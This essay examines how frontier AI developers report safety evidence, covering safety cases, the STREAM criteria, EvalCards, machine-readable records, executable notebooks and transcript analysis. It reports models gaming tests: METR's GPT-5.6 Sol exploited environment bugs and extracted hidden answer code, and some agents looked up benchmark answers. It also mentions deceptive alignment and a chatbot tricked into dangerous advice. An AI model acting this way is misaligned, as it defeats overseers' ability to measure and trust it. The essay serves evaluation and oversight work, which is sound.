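They illustrate their preferred approach with a GSN case whose top claim is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The case covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. It groups the controls on these hazards into development, deployment and the period afterwards. However, the evidence comes from published research rather than the records of one real system, so the example does not show that a developer could complete such a case.

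They also argue that the appeal to nuclear power and aviation fails if AI developers do not adopt those industries' techniques. This seems too strong, since an explicit argument could help a regulator even if it borrowed nothing from aviation. Engineers can usually trace a failure to a part or a design choice, whereas AI developers often cannot predict how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to struggle with AI. Developers will probably have to rely on testing more than aircraft makers do, but they should still take into account what came before the tests.

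### Choosing favourable evidence

The developer usually writes the safety case and usually wants to release the model. With enough pages, it can build a persuasive argument from whatever evidence suits it. Feakins and colleagues discuss two versions of this worry. Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing.

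Feakins and colleagues reply that both are describing safety cases done badly. Engineers call this "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what an organisation has already decided to do. The reply is only partly reassuring, because if industries with decades of experience still have this problem, AI companies probably will too.

Graphical notation helps with part of the problem. A GSN diagram of the invented case would show a gap under "full ability" if the developer had never tried to get past the refusals. But the diagram would look complete if the developer had run a second set of 40 tasks, on which the model solved 22, and left it out of the case.

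Explicit counter-evidence works better against omissions if the person looking for it can see everything. OpenAI's dissent has this advantage because a colleague may know about the second set of tasks, but the colleague also works for the company, and outsiders may never see the dissent. As 卜 describes the guidelines, auditors and internal oversight bodies can examine the safety cases, while the promise of public disclosure applies to incident investigations. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But they add that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so the rejection is weak evidence against using the two together.

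Independent reviewers have no stake in the release, but they often have less information than the developer. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes a review of a Google DeepMind safety case by a team that had only limited contact with the company. Each member first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the case's logic, built a model of the system and worked through four ways harm could occur. Outsiders can do much of this from the document alone, but they cannot tell from it whether the developer left out a bad result.

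Reviewers have not always agreed with developers. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said that reviewers disputed some details but agreed that the company had shown the risk to be very low. METR, however, was not persuaded by the February report's section on automated research. Numbered claims give reviewers specific statements to test. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November, will examine four such claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.

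### Comparing developers' arguments

The complaint that readers cannot compare arguments by different firms is harder to answer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats flexibility as a benefit, since developers can fit the argument to the system, but a company choosing between two models may see it as a drawback. Even one developer's documents can be hard to compare. Anthropic organised its February argument on sabotage by numbered claims, but its April update on Mythos Preview by threat model, method and evidence.

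Developers may also mean different things by "catastrophe". Clymer and colleagues define it as an event that causes billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* considers a broader range of dangers. Two firms could therefore both call their risk "low" but mean the risk of different events.

A common notation would help readers find the same parts of each argument, but it would not make the contents comparable. If a second invented developer reported that its model had solved 20% of a different set of tasks, the two diagrams could have the same shape, and readers could not tell which model was more dangerous.

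Feakins and colleagues want industry standards for particular hazards, like the levels carmakers use to decide how much they must reduce a risk. They also criticise a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case has to change with the system and its setting. These positions are compatible if the standards cover the measurements and leave the reasoning to the developer. Both invented developers could then make their own arguments for release, but they would have to run the same tasks and count refusals the same way.

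## The case for standard fields and machine-readable records

Companies may have good reasons to make different arguments for releasing a model, but they have no good reason to omit the number of tasks in a test. If a standard lists such facts in advance, readers will notice when one is missing and can compare the same fact across reports. If each fact also has its own labelled field, software can make the comparison, as it already can with the tagged figures in companies' accounts. Automated comparison would matter a good deal if hundreds of models came under the EU's rules, which the Code's drafting chairs warned could happen.

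### STREAM's 28 criteria

Some standards are meant for human readers and leave the report in prose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often left out basic details of method, and sometimes didn't clearly explain how the developer had changed a published test. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI took a published test of laboratory protocols and replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A reader who missed the change could easily compare the score with results on the original version.

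The criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and type of attacker in question, the scores that would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample task |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of tasks, the answer format, the scoring, and who wrote the answer key and graded the answers |
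| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and resources used |
| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did on the test, or why there is no such comparison and what readers should use instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the results that would have changed it, expected improvements, the time staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

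Some criteria depend on whether people or a model graded the answers. If people did, the developer describes the graders and how much they agreed. If a model did, the developer names it and says whether anyone compared its grades with those of a person or another model.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further one for full credit. On safeguards, for example, the developer must at least say which ones were active and whether the testers tried to get around them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard they tried and how much any refusals affected the results. It could give the number of tasks the model refused, which the invented developer's sentence leaves out.

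A reviewer awards one point if the report contains the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it contains only the minimum, and no points otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. They include half points because an incomplete report can still contain useful information.

STREAM's first version does not cover cyberattacks, but its criteria would fit the invented test well. The sentence "the model solved 30% of tasks, below our threshold" would probably earn half a point for giving a success rate. It would earn nothing for the number of tasks, the uncertainty or the safeguards.

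The paper also contains sample answers. In one, an invented model scores about 47% under standard conditions. Its score rises to about 64% when testers give it better supporting software and more resources, and count the best of five attempts. Both figures would be accurate, but a reader who saw only the lower one could badly underestimate what a determined attacker might do with the model.

### How STREAM's authors developed it

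The three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist, then merged their versions. They took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people tested a near-final draft by scoring two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the criteria in response.

STREAM is also designed to make empty answers harder to give. A question such as whether the report describes how the developer made the test is easy to answer vaguely, so STREAM includes narrower questions, such as what experience the people who wrote the test questions had and whether anyone independently checked the answer key.

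Some details could help an attacker, so STREAM allows developers to redact them. One model answer redacts the pathogen and laboratory procedure in a sample task but includes the approximate length of the answer and the task's difficulty, which was about average. Developers that have to leave out more lose no points if they give the information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement is much more useful to readers if the body has examined the elicitation methods and found them thorough than if it only confirms receiving them.

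STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a badly flawed test can score full points if the report lets readers see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. Every criterion also carries the same weight, so in a simple total, a developer loses as much for leaving out how it elicited the model's abilities as for leaving out how it recruited its graders.

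The authors tried the scoring on several real reports while drafting but illustrate it with a stylised report rather than scores for named companies. They think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The 28 criteria are not sufficient for human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on such studies.

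### EvalCards

A developer can meet many of STREAM's criteria in a few sentences each, but a model report may cover dozens of tests, so someone choosing among several models needs something shorter. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report test results and grouped the complaints into three kinds: readers often cannot reproduce the results, cannot find or understand them, or cannot hold anyone responsible for them.

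The proposed card (a different project from the similarly named Evaluation Cards) is a set of short tables. It lists the languages and the kinds of input and output, such as text or images, that the developer tested. For each capability, it gives the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method, so that readers always see a score with the conditions that produced it. Safety tests have their own table. Another table lists third-party risk assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link to the findings.

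Dhar and colleagues argue that earlier formats do not fully cover a model's evaluation results. The original model card has a section for results but does not require authors to link each score to a prompt and a metric. Other formats document a dataset, a benchmark or a complete AI service, so a reader would have to combine several of them to learn how one model performed.

They filled in sample cards from what developers had already published. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, lists 11 capability benchmarks but gives no metric for six of them. Its tables for safety tests and third-party assessments contain only "N.A." The card for another small model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, lists a safety score of 80.6 without a metric, so a reader can't tell what the score measures. These gaps would be much easier to miss in several pages of prose.

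However, "N.A" could mean that the developer did not run a test, that it ran one and kept the result private, or that the test did not apply. A good form would have a separate entry for each of these cases. The EU Code has a similar rule for serious incidents. A developer that lacks a required fact must say so.

Dhar and colleagues also want each card to include a way to challenge it. The developer would link to a form, name the team that handles complaints, and publish its deadlines for replying. An outside researcher who suspects a score is wrong may find this more useful than more results.

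### How Red Hat produces a card automatically

Someone has to fill in a card and keep it up to date. *Blueprints of Trust*, by engineers at the software company Red Hat, describes a system card that software would largely produce while a company builds its product:

1. The company adopts a schema written in JSON, a common text format for labelled values. The schema lists what the card must contain, including the model's version, its intended use, test results, known hazards and the safeguards against them.
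2. During the build, software fills in the fields from records the company already keeps. It takes the version from the list of models, for example, and the hazards from the system where engineers track problems.
3. A program validates the card by checking it against the schema.
4. The company adds a digital signature.
5. The card receives the same version number as the product release.
6. Software turns the record into a web page that people can read.

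Validation catches a missing field or a word where there should be a number, but it cannot catch an engineer typing 12 when the model solved 22 tasks. The signature lets readers confirm who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

Version numbers may be the most useful part for people who follow a model over time, because software can list every difference between two versions of a record. If Anthropic had published its June system card as such a record, anyone comparing the two versions would have seen at once that "low" had become "very low" in the summary.

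A customer's software could also use the card to block a product from deployment if the card has no security contact, lists a hazard without a mitigation, or lists safeguards older than those in the previous release. Companies that want to build on a model would benefit most, since they could apply the same rules to every supplier.

*Blueprints of Trust* proposes numbering safety hazards the way security researchers number software flaws. In its hypothetical example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company labels the hazard ASH-2025-0142, tightens a filter, changes the chatbot's instructions, and publishes a new version of the card that links the hazard to the fix. No central body assigns these numbers, so each company would have to issue its own. The Red Hat engineers admit this could produce overlapping numbers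 and confusion, but prefer it to having no numbers.

Red Hat has published a sample schema and code that generates a card, so the basic process works. It works best for facts that a company's build system already records, such as which version of a filter it installed. Somebody still has to decide whether the risk of a cyberattack is acceptable and write down why.

### What other formats record

Several other machine-readable formats serve different purposes. Golpayegani and colleagues proposed AI Cards in 2024 to document one intended use of an AI system, with a visual summary for people and linked data for software. According to *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), Compliance Cards record facts relevant to the EU AI Act, and a rules-based program uses those facts to predict whether a system complies. Every Eval Ever is a shared schema for test results, which different testing tools otherwise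 produce in different layouts.

SPDX and CycloneDX are standards from software security for listing the components of a piece of software. Companies use these lists to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Both standards have added fields for AI models.

| Format | What it mainly records | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cards | A system's purpose, technical details, context of use and risk management | Companies and authorities that exchange documents about a system |
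| Compliance Cards | Facts that determine duties under the EU AI Act | Developers and others checking compliance |
| Every Eval Ever | Scores, with the model, test and settings behind them | Researchers comparing results from many sources |
| SPDX | Software components, with AI fields for training, limitations and a safety risk level | Software suppliers, security teams and buyers |
| CycloneDX | Software components, with an optional model card that can hold scores and confidence intervals | Software suppliers, security teams and buyers |

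Every Eval Ever is the closest of these to the results section of a safety report. If a model turned out to be dangerous, a software inventory could help a company find every product that contains it. But putting a risk rating of "low" in an inventory instead of a system card would not make it easier to compare.

No single format covers everything the EU Code requires in a Model Report. A regulator would probably need to combine a schema for results with a written justification, and to set one definition for each field that developers must share.

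### The invented test as a record

The invented developer's test fits in ten fields:

```
test:                  cyberattack tasks
model_version:         not reported
tasks_attempted:       40
tasks_solved:          12
tasks_refused:         8
refusals_scored_as:    failure
attempts_per_task:     not reported
ci95_upper:            0.45
release_limit:         0.50
limit_compared_with:   ci95_upper
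```

Software can calculate the success rate from the counts, so the record does not need to include it. The field `ci95_upper` holds the upper end of the confidence interval, and a fuller schema would also record the formula used to calculate it. The last two fields set out the developer's rule for release, which appeared in the sentence only as "below our threshold".

A reader who knows the number of refusals can recalculate the result under other assumptions. Leaving out the refused tasks would put the upper end at about 55%. Scoring them as successes would make the rate 20 in 40, or 50%, and the upper end about 65%. The model meets the developer's rule under the developer's scoring, but not under either of these alternatives.

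The regulator can use this result to decide what to ask about, but not to conclude that the developer chose badly, because nobody knows how many of the eight tasks the model could have solved. A program could make the same calculation for every report the regulator receives and list those in which the decision to release depends on how the developer scored refusals. Officials can also see from the entries marked "not reported" what else to request.

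A schema can prevent some mistakes. For example, it can limit `refusals_scored_as` to "failure", "success" or "excluded", so that developers do not each invent their own wording. Checking that the solved and refused tasks together do not exceed the 40 attempted would normally need an additional rule.

### A public taxonomy of developers' choices

OpenAI has scored refusals as successes. According to Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra treats a refusal in a capability test as a sign that the model could have done the task but was unwilling to. OpenAI would therefore rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss a dangerous ability. If the invented developer had done the same, it would have reported 50% from the same 40 tasks and could not have released the model.

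Martino Lena accepts that OpenAI's choice is defensible and that the company at least partly disclosed it. She objects that the card presents it like any other technical detail, so readers may not realise that OpenAI made a judgement about which kind of error is worse. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. The Office could then see which companies regularly differ from the rest and ask why, but it would not tell them what to decide.

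The taxonomy would also cover decisions that don't appear in tables of results. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's alignment as a safeguard. She also cites Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. All of this was already public, so she thinks the Office could draft a first version without waiting for developers.

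The Code already requires developers to justify their criteria for accepting risk, but it largely lets them decide which other choices to explain. It would help if the regulator controlled a list of choices that developers must explain. Separating judgements of value from questions of fact is difficult, though. How to score a refusal is partly a factual question, since a developer can train a version of the model that does not refuse and test that instead. Even then the answer may be uncertain. McCaslin and colleagues point out that models with their safeguards removed sometimes score lower than the ordinary version, perhaps because the extra training damages their abilities. A useful list would therefore cover the evidence the developer had as well as the principle it followed.

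### Box-ticking

Critics of standard forms worry that developers will fill in every field and learn nothing. STREAM's rules give this worry some support. A developer that tests its model under only one set of conditions can still receive full credit on the criterion for alternative conditions if it explains why it ran no others. It can also receive full credit for an automated grader that it never checked against a person or another grader, if it gives a brief reason. A report could therefore score very well while describing a limited set of tests.

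McCaslin and colleagues would reply, rightly, that readers are better off knowing that a test was weak. An outside researcher can dismiss a result more quickly if the report states that nobody checked the grading. But people may treat a report's high score as approval of the model. A board member or journalist who hears that a report met 27 of 28 criteria may reasonably assume that the model did well.

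Automatic checks can encourage the same habit. If a customer's software blocks every product that has a hazard with a blank status, a supplier can pass the check by entering "mitigated", whether or not the fix works. The check still helps, because the supplier has signed a specific claim and an investigator can later ask for the evidence. But the customer should not take the absence of a warning as proof that the hazard was fixed.

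Forms may also draw effort towards whatever they include. If a standard has ten fields for benchmark scores and one for unexpected behaviour, staff under pressure to release a model will probably spend most of their time on the scores. McCaslin and colleagues describe STREAM as a first version and expect to revise it, which should make such imbalances easier to correct. Fields written into law would be harder to change.

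Long written arguments can have the same problems. The engineers who criticise "paper safety" have seen developers write them to justify decisions they had already made. A form at least makes omissions easy to spot, if it includes the right questions and leaves room to explain unusual answers.

### Whether software can read the prose instead

A more recent objection is that fixed fields are unnecessary, because language models can now read a 300-page report and extract the figures. Developers could keep writing reports however they like, and regulators could still get the figures in tables.

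PASTA, a tool built by Yang and colleagues, appears to support this. It uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with laws such as the EU AI Act, and it can check a system against five laws and bills in under two minutes for about $3. The researchers had three legal experts rate 324 pairs, each made up of one section of a description and one article of law. The experts scored from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was to the article and how seriously the system violated the article. This took each expert 8.7 hours on average.

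PASTA's scores followed the experts' fairly closely. The rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the pairs in exactly the same order, was 0.76 for relevance and 0.63 for violations. PASTA's violation score was within one point of the experts' in 94% of cases, but that figure is less impressive than it sounds because minor violations were common and PASTA did best on those. It tended to underrate severe violations. Yang and colleagues describe this as caution, but it is the wrong way to err for regulators, who most need to find the severe violations.

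PASTA also takes its input from a 23-section template in which users describe their system, rather than from ordinary reports. Participants in a separate study took about 28 minutes on average to complete the template. The results therefore show that a language model can do useful work with structured documents, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do with a system card in free prose.

*MetaGAI* tested extraction more directly by having ten language models fill in the fields of model cards and data cards from the text of research papers. It compared the results with reference cards that a group of language models, including two of the ten, had assembled from the papers and the projects' GitHub and Hugging Face pages. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, wrote accurate entries but left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and 30% of those in the reference data cards.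 Giving it the GitHub and Hugging Face pages as well made almost no difference, so *MetaGAI* concluded that the model was overlooking information in long texts rather than lacking it.

Some of the other models wrote well but left out much more. GPT-5-Mini scored 4.28 out of 5 for the quality of its model cards but filled in only about 22% of the fields. An official reading one of these cards might find every entry convincing and not realise how much was missing. In general, the models did best on explicit facts, such as a model's basic details, and worst on subjects such as ethical considerations, which the papers often barely covered.

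The best model may have had an advantage because it had also selected the evidence for the reference cards. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier. Today's are considerably stronger and probably miss less, so the 21% error rate may already be out of date, and a regulator should not reject extraction because of it. *MetaGAI* recommends treating the generated cards as drafts for a person to check, which still seems sensible when an omission could affect a decision about safety.

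The main difficulty, however, is that reports omit information, and better models will not fix that. If a developer writes only that "the model solved 30% of tasks, below our threshold", no software can extract the eight refusals from that sentence. A required field makes the developer supply the number of refusals, or state that it does not have it, before anyone reads the report.

Language models could still save developers a lot of work by drafting records from internal documents. But counts, such as the number of refusals, are simpler to get from the evaluation log that the developer's testing software normally keeps for each run. Once someone has defined what counts as a refusal, a short program can count the refusals in the log and enter the total in the record.

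## The case for notebooks and other reports that can be run

A developer that counts refusals with a program could give readers the program and the log as well as the total. Readers could then check the count themselves, or change a line of code to score the responses differently and see whether the model still met the limit. A machine-readable record makes figures easy to find, but readers still have to trust whoever produced them, because the underlying files stay with the developer. An executable report gives readers some of those files.

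### What a notebook would contain

A safety notebook would start from the evaluation log, which records the instructions, the model's outputs, the tools it used and the score for every attempt at every task. It would also need the code that scored the outputs and the calculation behind each figure. The developer would argue for its limit in text beside the code.

Some of this information is easily lost unless someone plans to keep it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a checklist for people who run tests, which covers whether they kept the settings actually used, the versions of the model and tools, and a record of failures and retries, in enough detail for a third party to reconstruct the run. Retries matter because reporting only the best of several attempts at each task measures something different from reporting a single attempt.

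For the invented developer, whose model solved 12 of 40 cyberattack tasks and refused 8, the central part of the notebook might look like this:

```
runs    = read_log("cyberattack_tasks")
total   = len(runs)                    # 40
solved  = count(runs, "solved")        # 12
refused = count(runs, "refused")       # 8

interval(solved, total)                # 18% to 45%
interval(solved, total - refused)      # 23% to 55%
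```

The developer can also insert numbers into the text directly from the calculation. If someone corrects a score in the log and runs the notebook again, every sentence and chart that depends on that score changes too. The same method works for words, and would have prevented the mismatch between the summary and the body of Anthropic's June system card.

### Recalculating, rescoring and rerunning

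"Running" a report can mean any of three things, which differ greatly in what they require and what they can prove.

| What the reader does | What the reader needs | Problems this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalculates** the figures from saved scores | The score for each attempt, and the code for the calculation | Arithmetic mistakes, or a conclusion that depends on one formula or exclusion |
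| **Rescores** the saved outputs | The full outputs, the answer key and the scoring code | A faulty grader, or a refusal or shortcut with the wrong label |
| **Reruns** the model on the tasks | The tasks, the test software and access to the same version of the model | A lucky run, weak elicitation, or an invented log |

Recalculating takes seconds on a laptop. Rescoring can also take little compute, because the model doesn't have to attempt the tasks again, and it can change a result considerably. METR found that a scoring bug in one of its task suites had led it to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Recalculating an average from the faulty scores could not have revealed the bug.

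Rerunning is the most demanding. Even with everything in the table, a reader may get a somewhat different result, because a model's outputs vary from run to run and the world around a test changes. Developers can control some of this, as Anthropic did in one evaluation by using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents so that others could repeat it without depending on the live web. Still, only a rerun can show that a log describes something the model really does, because the invented developer's notebook would correctly calculate 30% even if the developer had made up all 40 runs.

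### Recalculating the invented result

The interval in the notebook comes from the Wilson formula:

```
( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Here *p* is the measured success rate, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 successes in 40 tasks, *p* is 0.30. The formula puts the centre of the interval at about 31.8%, slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate, and extends it 13.7 percentage points in each direction. The result depends on how the developer treats the 8 refusals:

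| Treatment of refusals | Success rate | 95% interval | Upper end below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 12 of 40, or 30% | 18% to 45% | Yes |
| Excluded | 12 of 32, or 37.5% | 23% to 55% | No |

Excluding refusals hurts the developer in two ways. It raises the success rate, and it leaves fewer tasks, which makes the interval wider.

The choice of formula can also decide whether a model is released. Suppose the model had solved 14 of the 40 tasks. The Wilson formula puts the upper end at 50.5%, so the developer could not release the model. A simpler formula that many textbooks teach, *p* plus 1.96 times √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 49.8%, so the developer could release it. A notebook shows which formula was used, but a written report that gave only "35%, below our threshold" would hide the choice. A developer could make that choice innocently by accepting the default in its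 software.

A notebook is hardly necessary for a single percentage, because a record with ten fields already contains the counts and anyone can put them into the formula. The case for a notebook is much stronger when a figure comes from hundreds of runs that differ in length and difficulty, and a few totals are not enough to reproduce it.

### METR's three answers for one model

METR faced this kind of problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same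 basic software.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded the cheating attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The interval was so wide because excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

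The estimates all come from the same runs, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

METR explained all this in prose, so a careful author does not need a notebook to show that a result is fragile. However, readers of the post can only compare the treatments that METR chose. With a score and a cheating label for every run, they could recalculate the horizon under their own rule, such as excluding only the tasks where the environment had a bug. With the full outputs, they could also check METR's labels, which matters because the estimate depends on which cheating METR detected as well as how METR scored it. METR also suspects that its prompts and the wording of its tasks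 affect how often models cheat, but testing that would require running the model again.

Access may be difficult even when the evaluator is willing to share. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but an evaluator in that position could not freely publish every log.

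### How much a small sample can miss

The EU Code's minimum of five random samples per evaluation can help an official understand what a test looked like, but it is a poor way to find unusual behaviour.

If a behaviour occurs in a share *q* of outputs, the chance that *n* random samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Five samples give a 41% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 10% of outputs, but only a 5% chance for one that occurs in 1%. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the official would need 29 samples in the first case and 299 in the second.

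Refusals are more common than either in the invented test, occurring in 8 of the 40 runs. Even so, five runs picked at random from the 40 have about a 31% chance of including no refusals. An official who saw only those five might reasonably conclude that the model had attempted everything.

Rare behaviour can be the most important finding of a safety test. A model that tries to copy itself out of its test environment once in a hundred runs would worry a regulator much more than one that often formats its answers badly. The AI Office can request a larger sample, but it has to suspect a problem first.

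Complete logs solve the sampling problem but can be too long for an official to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a study in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The study produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Evaluators therefore increasingly use software, often a language model, to search logs for refusals, bugs and suspicious actions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses such tools to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, as it explains in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

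### What readers have found in full logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a pass or fail score leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret it. A model may pass because it found the answer online, or fail because a tool was broken. It may also pass after doing something that would be dangerous outside the test.

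They demonstrated this on τ-Bench Airline, which tests models as customer service agents for an airline. They looked for tasks that almost no model solved, especially those on which the more capable models did worse. Without seeing the original scores, two language models then read the logs and judged whether each answer should have counted as correct. The researchers also checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

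The researchers dropped these tasks and recalculated how often 13 models would solve a task in all five of five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The logs show that the original 20.8% was misleading, but the figures don't quite show that the benchmark had missed about half of the models' ability, as Kirgis and colleagues say. They imply an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so the score nearly doubled because half the tasks were removed from the calculation. The results don't show whether the models could have solved fair versions of those tasks, much as the invented model's results don't show what it could have done on the tasks it refused.

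Kirgis and colleagues also looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. A company choosing between the two would want to know about this difference, which the overall scores don't show.

Better-designed tests would certainly help, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that people would still need to read the logs, because nobody can anticipate every shortcut a capable model will find. GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests supports their argument.

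A more serious objection is that a language model that reads logs can make mistakes too. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as an open question how much such a model's results vary between repeated runs on the same logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the model's labels with human judgements on logs that nobody used to write its instructions. A notebook that relies on automated labels should therefore include those comparisons. Otherwise readers could recalculate the final percentage without knowing whether the labels behind it were right.

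### Inspect's logs and viewer

Much of the software for an executable report already exists. AISI maintains Inspect, an open-source program that tests language models and writes a log of each evaluation. AISI's *Log Files* explains that the log records the task, the model, the settings, the amount of text the model processed and any errors. It also holds the input, output, correct answer and score for every sample (Inspect's term for one test item). The logs follow a published schema, and other groups' software can read them. For example, the research organisation Transluce can import them into Docent, the tool that Kirgis and colleagues used.

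People who don't write code can open a log in a viewer, filter the samples by score, and select one to read the model's exchange with its tools and the reason for its score. AISI's *Log Viewer* describes how this exposes simple grading errors, such as a program that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. A developer can also publish the viewer and its logs as an ordinary website, so a system card could link a percentage to the runs used to calculate it.

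Inspect supports all three levels of checking. For recalculation, a reader can use the "exclude" command to remove a sample from the results, or "zero" to give it the score a model would have received for doing nothing. According to AISI's *inspect log*, each command recalculates the totals and stores the old score with the name of the person who changed it and the reason. These commands closely match the two treatments of refusals in the invented test.

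A reader can rescore the saved outputs with the original scorer or a different one. AISI's *Scoring Workflow* includes an example in which four language models from different companies grade the same answers. If the models disagreed widely, a reader would know to be cautious about a score from any one of them. Inspect can also extract the full configuration from a log and use it to rerun the evaluation, provided the reader has access to the model.

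AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. The record of changes is useful for honest colleagues, but it doesn't prevent someone from altering the file in another way before sending it. Readers can view a log or recalculate its totals without running code that the log names, but rescoring it or retrying a failed run can execute that code. AISI advises people to rescore or retry only logs they trust, so a regulator checking a company it may not trust would need to use an isolated computer.

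### Public logs and recalculation in research

Researchers already publish logs for ordinary capability tests. SWE-Bench and Terminal-Bench, which test programming and other computer work, have begun to release logs with their scores, and METR hosts some transcripts on a public website. The largest effort may be *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which collected 21,730 runs across nine benchmarks. In its logs, some models looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, and others booked flights with the wrong credit card.

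Other researchers have since used the leaderboard's data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models, after the collection had grown, and tried to separate the effect of the model from the effects of the benchmark and the surrounding software. Outsiders can do this kind of analysis when they have results for each run, but missing data limits it. Only nine of the models had been run on every benchmark, and many combinations of model and software were missing altogether. Researchers can use estimates to work around such gaps, but filling them means paying for more runs.

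*Agent Island* (2026) comes close to the kind of notebook described above, though its subject is a game in which language models make pitches, bargain in private and vote each other out. The paper is based on 999 logged games among 49 models. Anyone can use its supporting files to download exactly those logs, recalculate every model's estimated skill, and regenerate the paper's tables and figures. The files do not include the software that ran the games, so readers could not yet run new ones. The researchers planned to release the software after peer review.

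### Checks that run at every release

A report that is correct when released can be wrong a month later. Developers have tried to deal with this by connecting documents to the software that builds their products. In 2020 Google released the Model Card Toolkit, which could fill in parts of a model card from records of how a developer had trained and tested a model, and add charts of the results. The toolkit saved developers some work, and they could use it inside a notebook, but the finished card was normally a web page, and readers still saw only the results.

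*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) goes further by turning legal duties into 43 automatic checks. Some run before a company releases a new version, some can block the release, and others continue while customers use the product. Each check passes or fails and saves a record of the evidence, labelled with the relevant article of the EU AI Act.

One of the two test cases was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and drew on a collection of 84,000 documents. The company rebuilt the collection every week without reassessing the system. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. A simple check for this problem compares a digital fingerprint of the current documents with one from the last assessment, and fails if they differ and nobody has reassessed the system.

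The automatic checks found all eight problems that a team of lawyers and engineers had found by hand. The manual audit took 72 hours of work and the automatic one took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing failed checks. The time saved is useful, but the result comes from a single system, and the checks can find only the types of problem that someone has written a check for. Paul and Nandy warn against treating a pass as a substitute for legal judgement.

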